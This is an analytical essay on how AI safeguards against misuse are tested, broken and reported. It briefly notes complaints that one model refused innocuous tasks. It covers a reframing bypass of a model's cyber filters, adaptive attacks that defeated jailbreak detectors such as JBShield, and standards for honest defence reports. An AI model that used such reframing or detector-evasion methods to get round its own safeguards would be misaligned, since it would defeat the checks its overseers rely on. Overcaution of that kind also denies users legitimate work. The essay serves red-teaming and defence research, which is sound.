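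The government's decision is also weak evidence of how serious the bypass was, because officials had other concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy about how widely Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model. Nolan cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using Amazon's bypass, but no evidence for this has become public, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it.

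### What the bypass showed

Katie Moussouris, an expert on software vulnerabilities, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had collected open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the work as ordinary repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work, not a bypass. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an extract on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

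Anthropic's own account changed slightly. On the day of the withdrawal, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. Anthropic and Moussouris may be describing the same output, since one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw.

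The difference matters because of what Anthropic meant its filters to block. In a list published after the model's return, Anthropic classes repairing simple or known flaws as harmless, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. It classes developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should not do for the public. By that list, most of what Amazon obtained was fairly harmless, but the filters arguably should have blocked the exploit code. Anthropic still described the whole episode as routine defensive work.

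Anthropic's best argument was that other models could produce the same results. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight other models on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained little from getting these particular answers out of Fable 5.

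The comparison does not show how much the technique could have obtained from harder code. If weak models can find every flaw in a test set, the test cannot measure what a stronger model would add. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that a model must find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. He adds that the bypass did not unlock Mythos's most worrying ability, combining several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

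The government seems to have been more concerned about the underlying model than about Amazon's examples. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Haiku's ability to solve the examples would offer little reassurance if a simple change of wording gave access to even part of Mythos's ability.

Testers could largely settle this dispute by testing Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with the bypass, and Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards on code with flaws that Opus 4.8 usually misses. If Fable 5 found about as many flaws as Mythos 5, the government's concern would be well founded, but if it found no more than Opus 4.8, Anthropic would be right that the bypass added almost nothing. Moussouris says Amazon gave its prompts to Fable, Mythos and Opus models, so Amazon's report may contain some of this evidence. Anthropic's posts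 describe only the comparison on Amazon's original examples.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models were already doing similar work and that defenders needed the best tools available. Their argument about defenders deserves weight, but Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. The letter therefore does not independently confirm what the report contains.

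### Narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass can exist even when no universal jailbreak has been found, and on the public evidence that was the case here. Amazon's finding therefore did not refute Anthropic's launch claim. It does count against the stronger claim that the public could not get restricted cyber help from Fable 5, which some readers may have inferred from the word "safe".

Whether universal jailbreaks are the right concern depends on the type of harm. Anthropic had focused on them because an amateur building a weapon needs help with many steps. A skilled hacker, however, may need help with only one. "Narrow" is also ambiguous. Amazon's technique applied to one kind of task, but it worked on several pieces of code, and an attacker could try it on any program whose code was available. The technique's narrowness would be more reassuring if testers had shown that it fails on difficult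 targets.

Anthropic also stated its claim more broadly on 12 June than at launch. In its launch post, it said that specialist testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and mentioned UK AISI's progress. In its June statement, it said that "no testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak", without either qualification. The broader claim may still have been accurate, since UK AISI did not say that its method worked on most single questions, but Anthropic had left out the information readers needed to judge it.

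In the same statement, Anthropic said that nobody had disclosed even a narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is hard to reconcile with the system card, in which UK AISI reports that its jailbreaks sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after launch.

### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

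Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or say how much they differed from Amazon's originals. The figure comes from another static test, since it measures resistance to a known technique that the classifier was trained to stop.

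The company also reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), an independent news report, also attributes this praise to Anthropic. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so its opinion would carry considerable weight if it published its methods and results. Because the reported praise covers the old safeguards too, it is poor evidence that the new classifier was a large improvement.

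Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. People had already complained about false alarms at launch. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, an IBM security researcher said Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argued that this had happened. Anthropic's admission supports her on the direction of the change, but the company gave no figure, so nobody outside it can say how large the change was.

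On 30 June, Anthropic still said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that experts were continuing to look for one. It did not give a final result from UK AISI, which had not finished its tests at launch. It also did not add Amazon's finding to the system card at the time. The card's change log for 11 and 25 June lists corrections to spelling, figures and other results, but does not mention the bypass. Notices on the launch post did say that Anthropic had suspended and then restored the model.

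### Later changes to the filters

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model while working on a more precise filter. It loosened the restriction on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with everyday questions, such as those about symptoms or lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

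In August, Anthropic gave a figure for the false alarms it had removed. It said it had checked that the new biology filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no attack success rate for it. On 30 June it had given a figure for the attack it blocked, but none for the extra false alarms. Readers need both figures to tell whether a filter has become more accurate or only stricter or looser.

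Anthropic later changed the cyber filters too. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, Anthropic designed the new model's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before but let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. That was the main activity in Amazon's report. The change fits Moussouris's view that such work mostly helps defenders, but it does not settle whether Anthropic should have allowed the exploit code.

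On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He did not withdraw the claim about Fable 5, but the pause contrasted with the company's judgment in June that its filters were "robust enough for a general release".

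## How do corrections reach the research record?

A research paper stays in circulation after the defence it describes has been broken. The correction often appears in somebody else's paper, where readers of the original may never see it. TAR's inventors reduced their claim in a later version of their paper, but the circuit breakers paper appeared in its conference's proceedings with its original figures, months after outsiders had published much worse ones.

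### What can happen to the paper

When outsiders refute a robustness claim, several things can happen to the paper that made it:

- The authors post a revised preprint. Preprint servers usually keep the older versions, so readers can compare them.
- The authors add a note to the page where they share their code. This warns people who are about to use the defence, but not people who only read the paper.
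- A journal prints a critical comment and links it to the original.
- Other researchers publish a paper of their own.
- The authors or the publisher retract the paper.
- Nothing changes.

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, which makes formal corrections and retractions unlikely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper after accepting it, and no procedure for attaching a correction. These conferences cannot force authors to withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake.

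Critics often use informal channels. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples, a researcher found that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned rival. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Early criticism of circuit breakers also came in a forum post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Formally published critiques can also receive little attention. A critique of a well-known paper on adversarial images, published in the online journal Distill, has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

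### Why a failed defence is not grounds for retraction

A retraction marks a paper's findings as unreliable, usually because of a serious error or misconduct. Papers whose defences were later broken mostly report their experiments accurately, but their conclusion that attacks they hadn't tested would also fail was wrong. Qi and colleagues, for example, reproduced TAR's original figures but refuted its claim.

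Retracting such papers would discard accurate results that later researchers can learn from. It could also discourage inventors from releasing their models and code. Outsiders would have found it much harder to re-test TAR and circuit breakers without these releases. Retraction makes sense when authors invented their results, or when they will not correct an error that makes their measurements wrong. A corrected version was enough for the software bug that affected TAR's tests.

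Some papers are hard to correct because their claims are too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a complaint by Nicholas Carlini about InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private. Its inventors called it private without defining the word, so no attack could count as breaking it.

### Two papers after their claims failed

| | Circuit breakers | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Version compared | NeurIPS 2024 proceedings | Latest preprint |
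| Main outside results | July and August 2024 | December 2024 |
| Claim in the abstract | Still covers "powerful unseen attacks" | "Hundreds" of fine-tuning steps, originally "thousands" |
| Main figures | Embedding attack still at 15.7% and 9.6% | Up to 26 attacks, originally 28 |
| What readers learn about the change | No mention of the outside results | Abstract and introduction don't mention the earlier claim |

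NeurIPS 2024 took place in December, so Zou and colleagues probably had time to mention the outside results. They could have done so without changing their main conclusion. If Schwinn and Geisler's like-for-like figures replaced the two original figures for the embedding attack, the average attack success rates would rise from 9.8% to about 14% on Mistral and from 3.8% to about 8% on Llama 3. Both would still be far below the averages for the undefended models.

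The omission of the human attackers' results matters more, because they concern the scope of the claim. NeurIPS requires authors to state in a checklist whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Zou and colleagues answered yes, but people who read only the abstract would not learn about the single-turn limit or that human attackers had already broken the defence.

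Tamirisa and colleagues handled their correction better. Their threat model now gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable attack, and the ICLR 2025 proceedings version also has the reduced claim, so new readers get the right figure. But readers who remember "thousands" have to compare versions to learn that the number fell, and at least one popular preprint-listing website still has the original abstract. A sentence in the new abstract saying that this version replaces a stronger claim would have helped new and returning readers.

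Two papers are too few to estimate how often authors correct failed claims. The MELON, Data Sentinel, MetaSecAlign and JBShield papers still need to be checked for amendments. A useful survey would compare the first and latest versions of each broken defence's paper and code page, and record the date of any change.

Corrections also lose detail as they spread. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) report that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers with only three changes to the original attack. This is accurate, but one of those changes was a looser way of counting successes. Without it, the attack succeeded on just over half of the requests. Readers who see only the 100% figure may therefore think circuit breakers are weaker against this attack than they are, while those who know only the original circuit breakers paper will overestimate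 them.

### A defence broken and rebuilt in one paper

Derya and Sunar reported breaking a published defence called JBShield. They used what they learned to design a replacement, then attacked that too.

JBShield calculates two scores from a model's representations of a prompt, one for how toxic the prompt seems and one for how much it resembles a known type of jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds, so an attacker can escape detection by lowering either score below its threshold. JBShield's developers had reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive version of GCG, a string-search attack. According to Derya and Sunar, the developers did not describe this attack in detail or publish its code, so nobody could check whether it was a strong test.

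Derya and Sunar wrote their own adaptive attacks, which had full access to the model and the defence and could use up to 600 search steps per request. They tested 100 HarmBench requests on Llama 3 8B. They calculated the attack success rate only over requests for which the search produced a candidate, so the last column below converts it to successes per 100 requests tested.

| What the attack targeted | Requests with a candidate | Reported ASR | Successes per 100 requests |
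|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| JBShield's toxicity score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Over all 100 requests, the combined attack did no better than targeting the toxicity score alone, although Derya and Sunar present it as the strongest. Either result refutes the 0% claim for this model. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so the exact rate is uncertain. But the detector's failure does not depend on the judge, because none of the 88 candidates from the combined attack reached the toxicity threshold.

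JBShield also has a second part, which adjusts the model's representations to steer it back towards safe answers. With this part switched on, the combined attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt did not fix the problem, as the success rate against the detector still ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

The replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks at more of the model. It starts from the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts. RTV measures how closely a new prompt's representations align with this direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. It then calculates how unusual the list is compared with ordinary prompts:

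d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here μ is the average list for a group of ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together within the group. RTV calculates a prompt's distance d from two groups, one of harmless prompts and one of plainly worded harmful prompts. If the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, RTV flags the prompt as a likely jailbreak. Plainly worded harmful prompts pass because RTV leaves those for the model to refuse.

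With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 133. This was a static test, so Derya and Sunar then designed two attacks against RTV itself. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

The 7% is encouraging, but with 100 requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3% to 14%. Most searches hit or neared the 600-step limit, so a higher limit might raise the figure. But the successful searches took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that running the same attack for longer would not raise it much, though a different attack might.

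RTV's results on older jailbreaks show where such an attack could start. Of 50 prompts reworded by PAIR, RTV caught 58% and JBShield 77%. Of those from another automated attack, AutoDAN, RTV caught 72% and JBShield 97%. Averaged over nine standard attacks, RTV detected about 90% and JBShield about 95%. JBShield has an advantage in this comparison because it needs 30 examples of each type of attack and assumes the defender knows which type to expect, while RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

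The model may still refuse a missed prompt, so not every miss is a successful attack. But an attacker free to choose would probably try fluent rewording, such as PAIR, before a search that takes hundreds of steps. Derya and Sunar did not adapt PAIR to RTV, so the 7% applies to only one family of attacks. They also tested only one model and no attackers who can manipulate embeddings directly. They plan to release their code after peer review, which would let others run the kind of check that JBShield's missing attack code prevented.

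### Shared records of attacks and defences

Researchers on image classifiers built two public records so that readers would not have to search through later papers to learn whether a defence still holds. One, robust-ml.org, lists defences with their threat models and claimed accuracy, next to links to outside analyses that tested the claims. The list relies on submissions, so a defence without an outside analysis may be either strong or ignored.

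RobustBench runs its own tests on every entry using AutoAttack, the set of attacks used in the 2020 re-test of 49 image models, and ranks the models by their accuracy under attack. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard can show the lower accuracy as the best known result. It can also flag entries for which the standard test may be unreliable. RobustBench generally excludes defences that add randomness or block gradients, because AutoAttack may fail against them for technical reasons. This exclusion makes its rankings more trustworthy but leaves out many of the defences that most need outside testing.

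Language models are harder to rank this way. RobustBench can define an attack as any change to a picture below a certain size, but there is no comparable limit on what a user may type. JailbreakBench, launched in 2024, standardises 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones, a judge and the models' settings. People who submit an attack also supply the prompts it produced, so others can easily check a reported success by running them again. Replaying those prompts against a new defence is only a static test, so a defence can look strong on such a leaderboard until someone submits an attack tuned to it.

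More recent projects, such as FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard and TamperBench, focus on testing current systems. Both can make old results look out of date, but only the authors or the publisher can put a notice on the paper that first made a claim.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that major conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. The original authors could respond during the review. Critics could also challenge misleading interpretations of results that do reproduce, such as TAR's original figures.

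Conferences already publish some refutations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* appeared at ICML, one of the largest. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques are harder to get accepted, because reviewers may not care about the earlier paper or may have connections to its authors. They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotes and personal experience, and several of the refutations they cite are their own. Their argument seems most convincing for small corrections. A short report that corrects one row of a table probably can't get into a conference on its own merits, although a study that breaks a dozen defences can.

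The track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. Requiring critiques to address central claims would help with the petty ones. Refutations that are themselves wrong are harder to guard against. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict standards and several rounds of exchange between critics and reviewers. They mention a team that reported breaking an image defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

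Schaeffer and colleagues propose a track only for refutations, which would reward critiques that change widely held beliefs. Under that standard, the track would probably reject a careful attack that fails to break a defence, because the result changes nobody's mind. The published record already contains too few reports of defences that held, and the track could make that imbalance worse.

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track and included it in a panel on research integrity. For 2026 it made two changes that partly address the proposal. One lets authors label a main-track paper as "Negative Results", but NeurIPS (2026) requires a high standard of originality and significance, which a paper that breaks one defence with a known attack might not meet.

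The other change is closer to what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 by inviting researchers to repeat published experiments, became an official NeurIPS track, which NeurIPS (2026) described in its May newsletter as an experiment. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and they remain part of that journal's proceedings rather than those of NeurIPS. The first papers are due to be presented in Sydney at the conference that opens on 6 December 2026.

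NeurIPS's post *MLRC 2026* announces a track in which failed reproductions count as much as confirmations. This is an advantage over a track for refutations alone, because a team that tries and fails to break a defence could also publish. The track also accepts studies that extend a claim to new settings, which could include testing a defence with stronger attacks.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* does not commit NeurIPS to linking a reproduction to the original paper or giving the original authors a formal right to respond. It also covers only reproductions of papers published since 2025 at leading machine-learning conferences and journals. A new test of TAR would qualify because TAR was published at ICLR 2025, but a new test of circuit breakers would not, because that work was published at NeurIPS in 2024.

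## What should the first report of a defence contain?

The first report of a defence should give outsiders enough detail to attack the same system under the same rules, and it should state the limits of its evidence. Much of the advice on such reports goes back to a checklist for image classifiers that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. They included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations whose flaws it would have revealed. Newer guidance adapts the idea to language models, which need extra items on judges, human attackers and refusals of harmless requests.

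Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest image defences, does not satisfy them all. The nine items below have the same limits. They help a reviewer find gaps, but a report that covers all nine can still be wrong.

| Item | What to report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
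| Exact version | Model, filters, system prompt, randomness setting, tools, date | Nobody can tell whether a later attack broke the same system |
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the attacks left out | Nobody can tell whether a break refutes the claim or narrows it |
| Adaptive attacks | What the team designed or tuned for this defence, and how | Old attacks flatter the defence: 18% on Gemini 2.5, against 94.6% for new ones |
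| Success against budget | Results at several budgets chosen beforehand | One figure hides how quickly protection wears off |
| Informed human attackers | How many, for how long, and what they knew | Automated searches miss attacks that people find |
| Checked judge | Error rates against human ratings of the same outputs | Empty answers count as successes, or real ones go unnoticed |
| Harm to ordinary use | Harmless requests refused, tasks failed, added cost and delay | A stricter threshold looks like a better defence |
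| Unfavourable results | The worst attack and the worst run, as well as averages | TAR's average over 28 attacks hid the few that worked |
| Access for others | Code, weights, attack prompts or a test account | Nobody could check JBShield's 0% |

### Which system and which attackers

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting separate results for each major deployment. A company may offer the same model in a chat app with an output filter and to software developers without one. A single figure for the model would then mislead at least one group of customers.

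The threat model needs the same precision. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which summarises the institute's 2025 guide for AI companies, sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step is to turn a usage policy into a testable requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Narisetty and colleagues, who work on AI agents, go further and state what an attacker might damage or steal, which text the agent trusts, and which text the attacker controls. They do this because disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model.

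Carlini and colleagues add that if a defence depends on a replaceable secret, attackers must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A fixed set of random numbers added to every output would fail this condition, because an attacker could recover the numbers by subtraction.

Developers should also say which kinds of attack they did not test. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) asks those who build prompt-injection defences to list the kinds of attack they tested and the kinds they assumed to be out of scope. For example, an attacker might split an instruction into fragments, make it take effect only under certain conditions, or use it to alter an agent's memory. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, calls for attack sets that include every class of technique. That would be better, but few teams could manage it for a new defence. If they list what they left out,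 the next tester at least knows where to start.

### Attacks by people who want the defence to fail

After building a defence, researchers need to "completely switch their frame of mind" and try to show that it does not work, according to Carlini and colleagues. They suggest several checks on whether a failed attack was a fair test:

- Double the number of search steps. If the success rate rises, the search had not finished.
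- Run the attack on a similar model without the defence, where it should succeed.
- Try any newly invented attack on a defence that others have already broken.
- Remove the limits on the attacker. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake.

They also prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of similar, untuned ones. Variety matters because a defence can make one attack less successful and another more so. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. With up to ten steps per request, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original to 75% on the version with extra training. GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Testing only PAIR would have made the training look like a clear improvement.

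An attacker who takes the defence into account can do better than one who ignores it but has more trial queries. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) tested attackers who chose between attacks after a number of trial queries. Against a defended Gemma 3 model, an attacker who took the defence into account reached an average risk score of 0.85 with four trials, while one who ignored it reached 0.57 with 16. The gap on Gemma 4 was smaller but in the same direction. The pattern did not hold on Qwen 3.8, where every score was below 0.05 and the better strategy depended on the number of trials.

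An honest report can still give a low attack success rate, because tuned attacks do not always succeed. None of the four adaptive attackers in *AutoPI* broke more than 6.2% of the scenarios on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, or 10.5% when the workspace tasks were excluded. The paper also shows how to label a weaker test. It replays existing attacks against three further defences without adapting them, and describes the resulting success rates as lower bounds.

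Human attackers need to know about the defence too, and Nasr and colleagues urge companies to give these attackers details of every protection in the system. The report should include how many people took part, how long they spent, and how the team counted their effort. In the bounties for Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked. This excluded people who might have been using their access for other work. The rule is sensible, but a different cut-off would change the number of queries per vulnerability, one of the main results.

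### Unlimited attackers or realistic budgets

The sharpest disagreement in this guidance is about the resources an attacker may use. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who takes as long as necessary, and Nasr and colleagues take a similar view.

A limit on computing power rarely matches a real limit on attackers. Carlini and colleagues see few plausible situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. A determined attacker can also find failures that ordinary testing would miss. For example, if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

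Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for realistic budgets. They imagine two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, although the second takes ten times the effort to break. Researchers in other areas of computer security measure this effort as the work factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence does enough if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* adds that each query costs money and that a run of suspicious queries may get the attacker noticed.

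To decide whether to release a model, companies also need to estimate how much effort an attack takes. A test with an unlimited attacker is little help if nearly every system fails it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each member of a red team works through a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many that person has fulfilled against the time spent. The developer then adjusts the curves to account for protections tested separately, such as account bans, and uses the adjusted curves to estimate the expected harm.

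However, measures of effort can mislead. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. GCG needed 20 times as many on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, and each step of the attack takes roughly that much more computation, so most of the increase comes from the model's size rather than greater resistance. An attacker could also use simple jailbreak templates, which reached the same success rate on the larger model with about a seventeenth of the computation.

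*TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks spread over several messages, proposes a simpler measure:

cost per success = average effort per request / ASR.

Suppose attackers use an average of 30 queries per request and succeed on 10% of requests. They then need an average of 300 queries per success. If a success against the undefended model takes ten queries, the defence has made attacks take 30 times as many queries. This measure is easy to understand, but it is undefined when the attack success rate is zero. It is also of little use for universal jailbreaks, which may take weeks to find but almost no effort to reuse.

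The first report of a defence should include a curve of attack success against the attacker's budget. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The first figure is relevant to casual misuse and the last to a patient attacker. Treating the attempts as independent would have predicted about 99% after 100, so the rate had to be measured. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend choosing the budgets before the test, which stops researchers from picking a flattering point afterwards. Researchers should also report whether the curve had levelled off.

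Which part of the curve matters depends on whether anyone can enforce the budget. A company can ban accounts that send thousands of suspicious queries, so assuming a limited budget is reasonable for its own service if the company shows that the bans work. Nobody can limit attempts on downloaded weights, so the result at the highest budget is the one that matters for open models. A defence that fails only at high budgets still raises the budget an attack needs, and the report should claim exactly that.

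### Judges, ordinary users and awkward results

The team should compare its automated judge's verdicts with human ones on outputs from the attacks in the report, and give the false-positive and false-negative rates so that readers can correct the attack success rate. It should repeat this comparison in each language it tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a joint test in which government institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated judges differed materially from human experts in several languages, especially Japanese and Telugu.

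The first report should give a defence's harm to ordinary use alongside its attack success rate (ASR), because a defence can usually improve one by worsening the other. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve covering every possible threshold. For a filter, this curve would plot the share of attacks blocked against the share of harmless requests blocked, so readers could compare two filters at the same false alarm rate. Ulurmak and Kurban also ask for delay and computing costs in the same table.

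Sources differ on whether to combine these results. GovAI sketches overall "safeguard levels" that would show whether a deployment is adequately protected against particular kinds of attacker. Ulurmak and Kurban argue against combining different kinds of evidence into a single safety score. An overall level would help someone deciding whether to approve a release, but outside testers cannot do much with it unless the report also gives the separate results.

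Some developers already publish results that count against their own defences. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers showed that information can leak indirectly from their system, and that Progent's developers attacked the language model that writes its rules. Narisetty and colleagues were also careful about their own result, writing that their failure to break Progent was consistent with such defences being harder to attack but did not establish it.

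A second disagreement is about openness. Carlini and colleagues want full source code and the exact trained models from the paper. When Athalye and his co-authors re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. UK AISI accepts that some details of a company's safeguards are commercially sensitive and needn't be shared with everyone. It suggests that outside experts gather or review the evidence, and that the company publish its reasoning, redacted if necessary.

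There is little reason to withhold the code for an academic defence, because the defence protects nobody until someone adopts it. A company might help criminals by publishing every detail of a filter it already uses, but it can still give those details to the people it invites to attack the filter. If it doesn't, it should disclose that in the report, because the result then applies only to attackers who lack that knowledge.

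### What zero successes means

A report that found no successful attacks still needs to give an upper limit for the ASR. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If no attack succeeds in 240 trials, the upper bound on the defence's failure rate is 3/240, or 1.25%, so the result is compatible with a defence that fails once in every 80 attempts. If no attack succeeds in 40 trials, the bound is about 7%.

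The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Sending 24 requests ten times each gives less information than sending 240 different requests once, because the repeated attempts are likely to fail for the same reason. If the 15,000 failed attacks on the output filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* had been independent, the bound would be 0.02%. But a full campaign in that study contained 5,000 messages, with each round building on the last, so the total could represent as few as three campaigns. Three independent trials with no successful attacks give an upper bound of 63%.

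The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If a team picks 240 prompts at random from a public collection, the 1.25% applies to other prompts from that collection, but not to new attacks written by someone who has studied the defence, however large n is. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that open-ended red-teaming, in which attackers change their methods as they learn, is good at discovering failures but cannot show how common they are unless the team also specifies how it sampled the attacks. A report on that kind of test should give the hours spent and the methods used, and leave out the percentage.

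A poor judge weakens the bound further. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, zero recorded successes in 240 trials gives a bound of about 1.7%.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Consider the claim "our defence stops jailbreaks". Suppose the defence is an output filter, and the team that built it has the following invented results. A fixed set of published jailbreaks failed on all 240 harmful requests. A search tuned to the filter succeeded on 12 of the 240 within ten queries and on 60 within 1,000. Three people who knew the filter's rules tried 20 requests and between them broke nine. The filter also blocked 20 of 1,000 harmless requests. The evidence supports this:

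> Version 1.3 of our filter, protecting one open model at its default settings, blocked a fixed set of published jailbreaks on all 240 harmful requests we tried (the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.25% for similar requests and attacks). A text-only attack that we tuned to the filter succeeded on 5% of requests within 10 queries and 25% within 1,000, and the rate was still rising. Three people who knew the filter's rules and worked for eight hours each got past it on 9 of 20 requests. The filter blocked 2% of harmless requests. We did not test conversations of several messages, languages other than English, or attackers who have the model's weights.

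This is too long for a title or the first line of an abstract, where many readers stop. A shorter version could be "Our filter blocks published jailbreaks, but an attack tuned to it succeeded on 25% of requests within 1,000 queries." This omits most of the conditions but keeps the least favourable result from the automated tests. "Our filter blocked 100% of published jailbreaks" would be equally accurate but far more misleading, because it leaves that result out.

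The longer version also makes the claim easier to test. An outsider who reaches 60% within 1,000 text-only queries on comparable requests has refuted part of it, while one who breaks the filter with a long conversation has added a result for a case the team had already said it did not test.

### The cost for small groups

A small group might object that it lacks the resources for all this. The original version of GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce one short string of text. Nasr and colleagues also had hundreds of people compete for prizes. If conferences demanded evidence on that scale, only large companies could publish defences.

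Much useful testing costs far less. Ehghaghi and colleagues' two simpler attacks each took about half an hour to an hour to run on 200 requests with a single graphics processor. A reduced version of GCG took three to ten hours. Ten repetitions of all three attacks on one model would take roughly 40 to 120 hours and cost $80 to $240 at a rental price of $2 an hour. These were standard attacks on small models with at most ten steps per request, so they are only a starting point. Designing an attack for a particular defence mostly takes thought and time.

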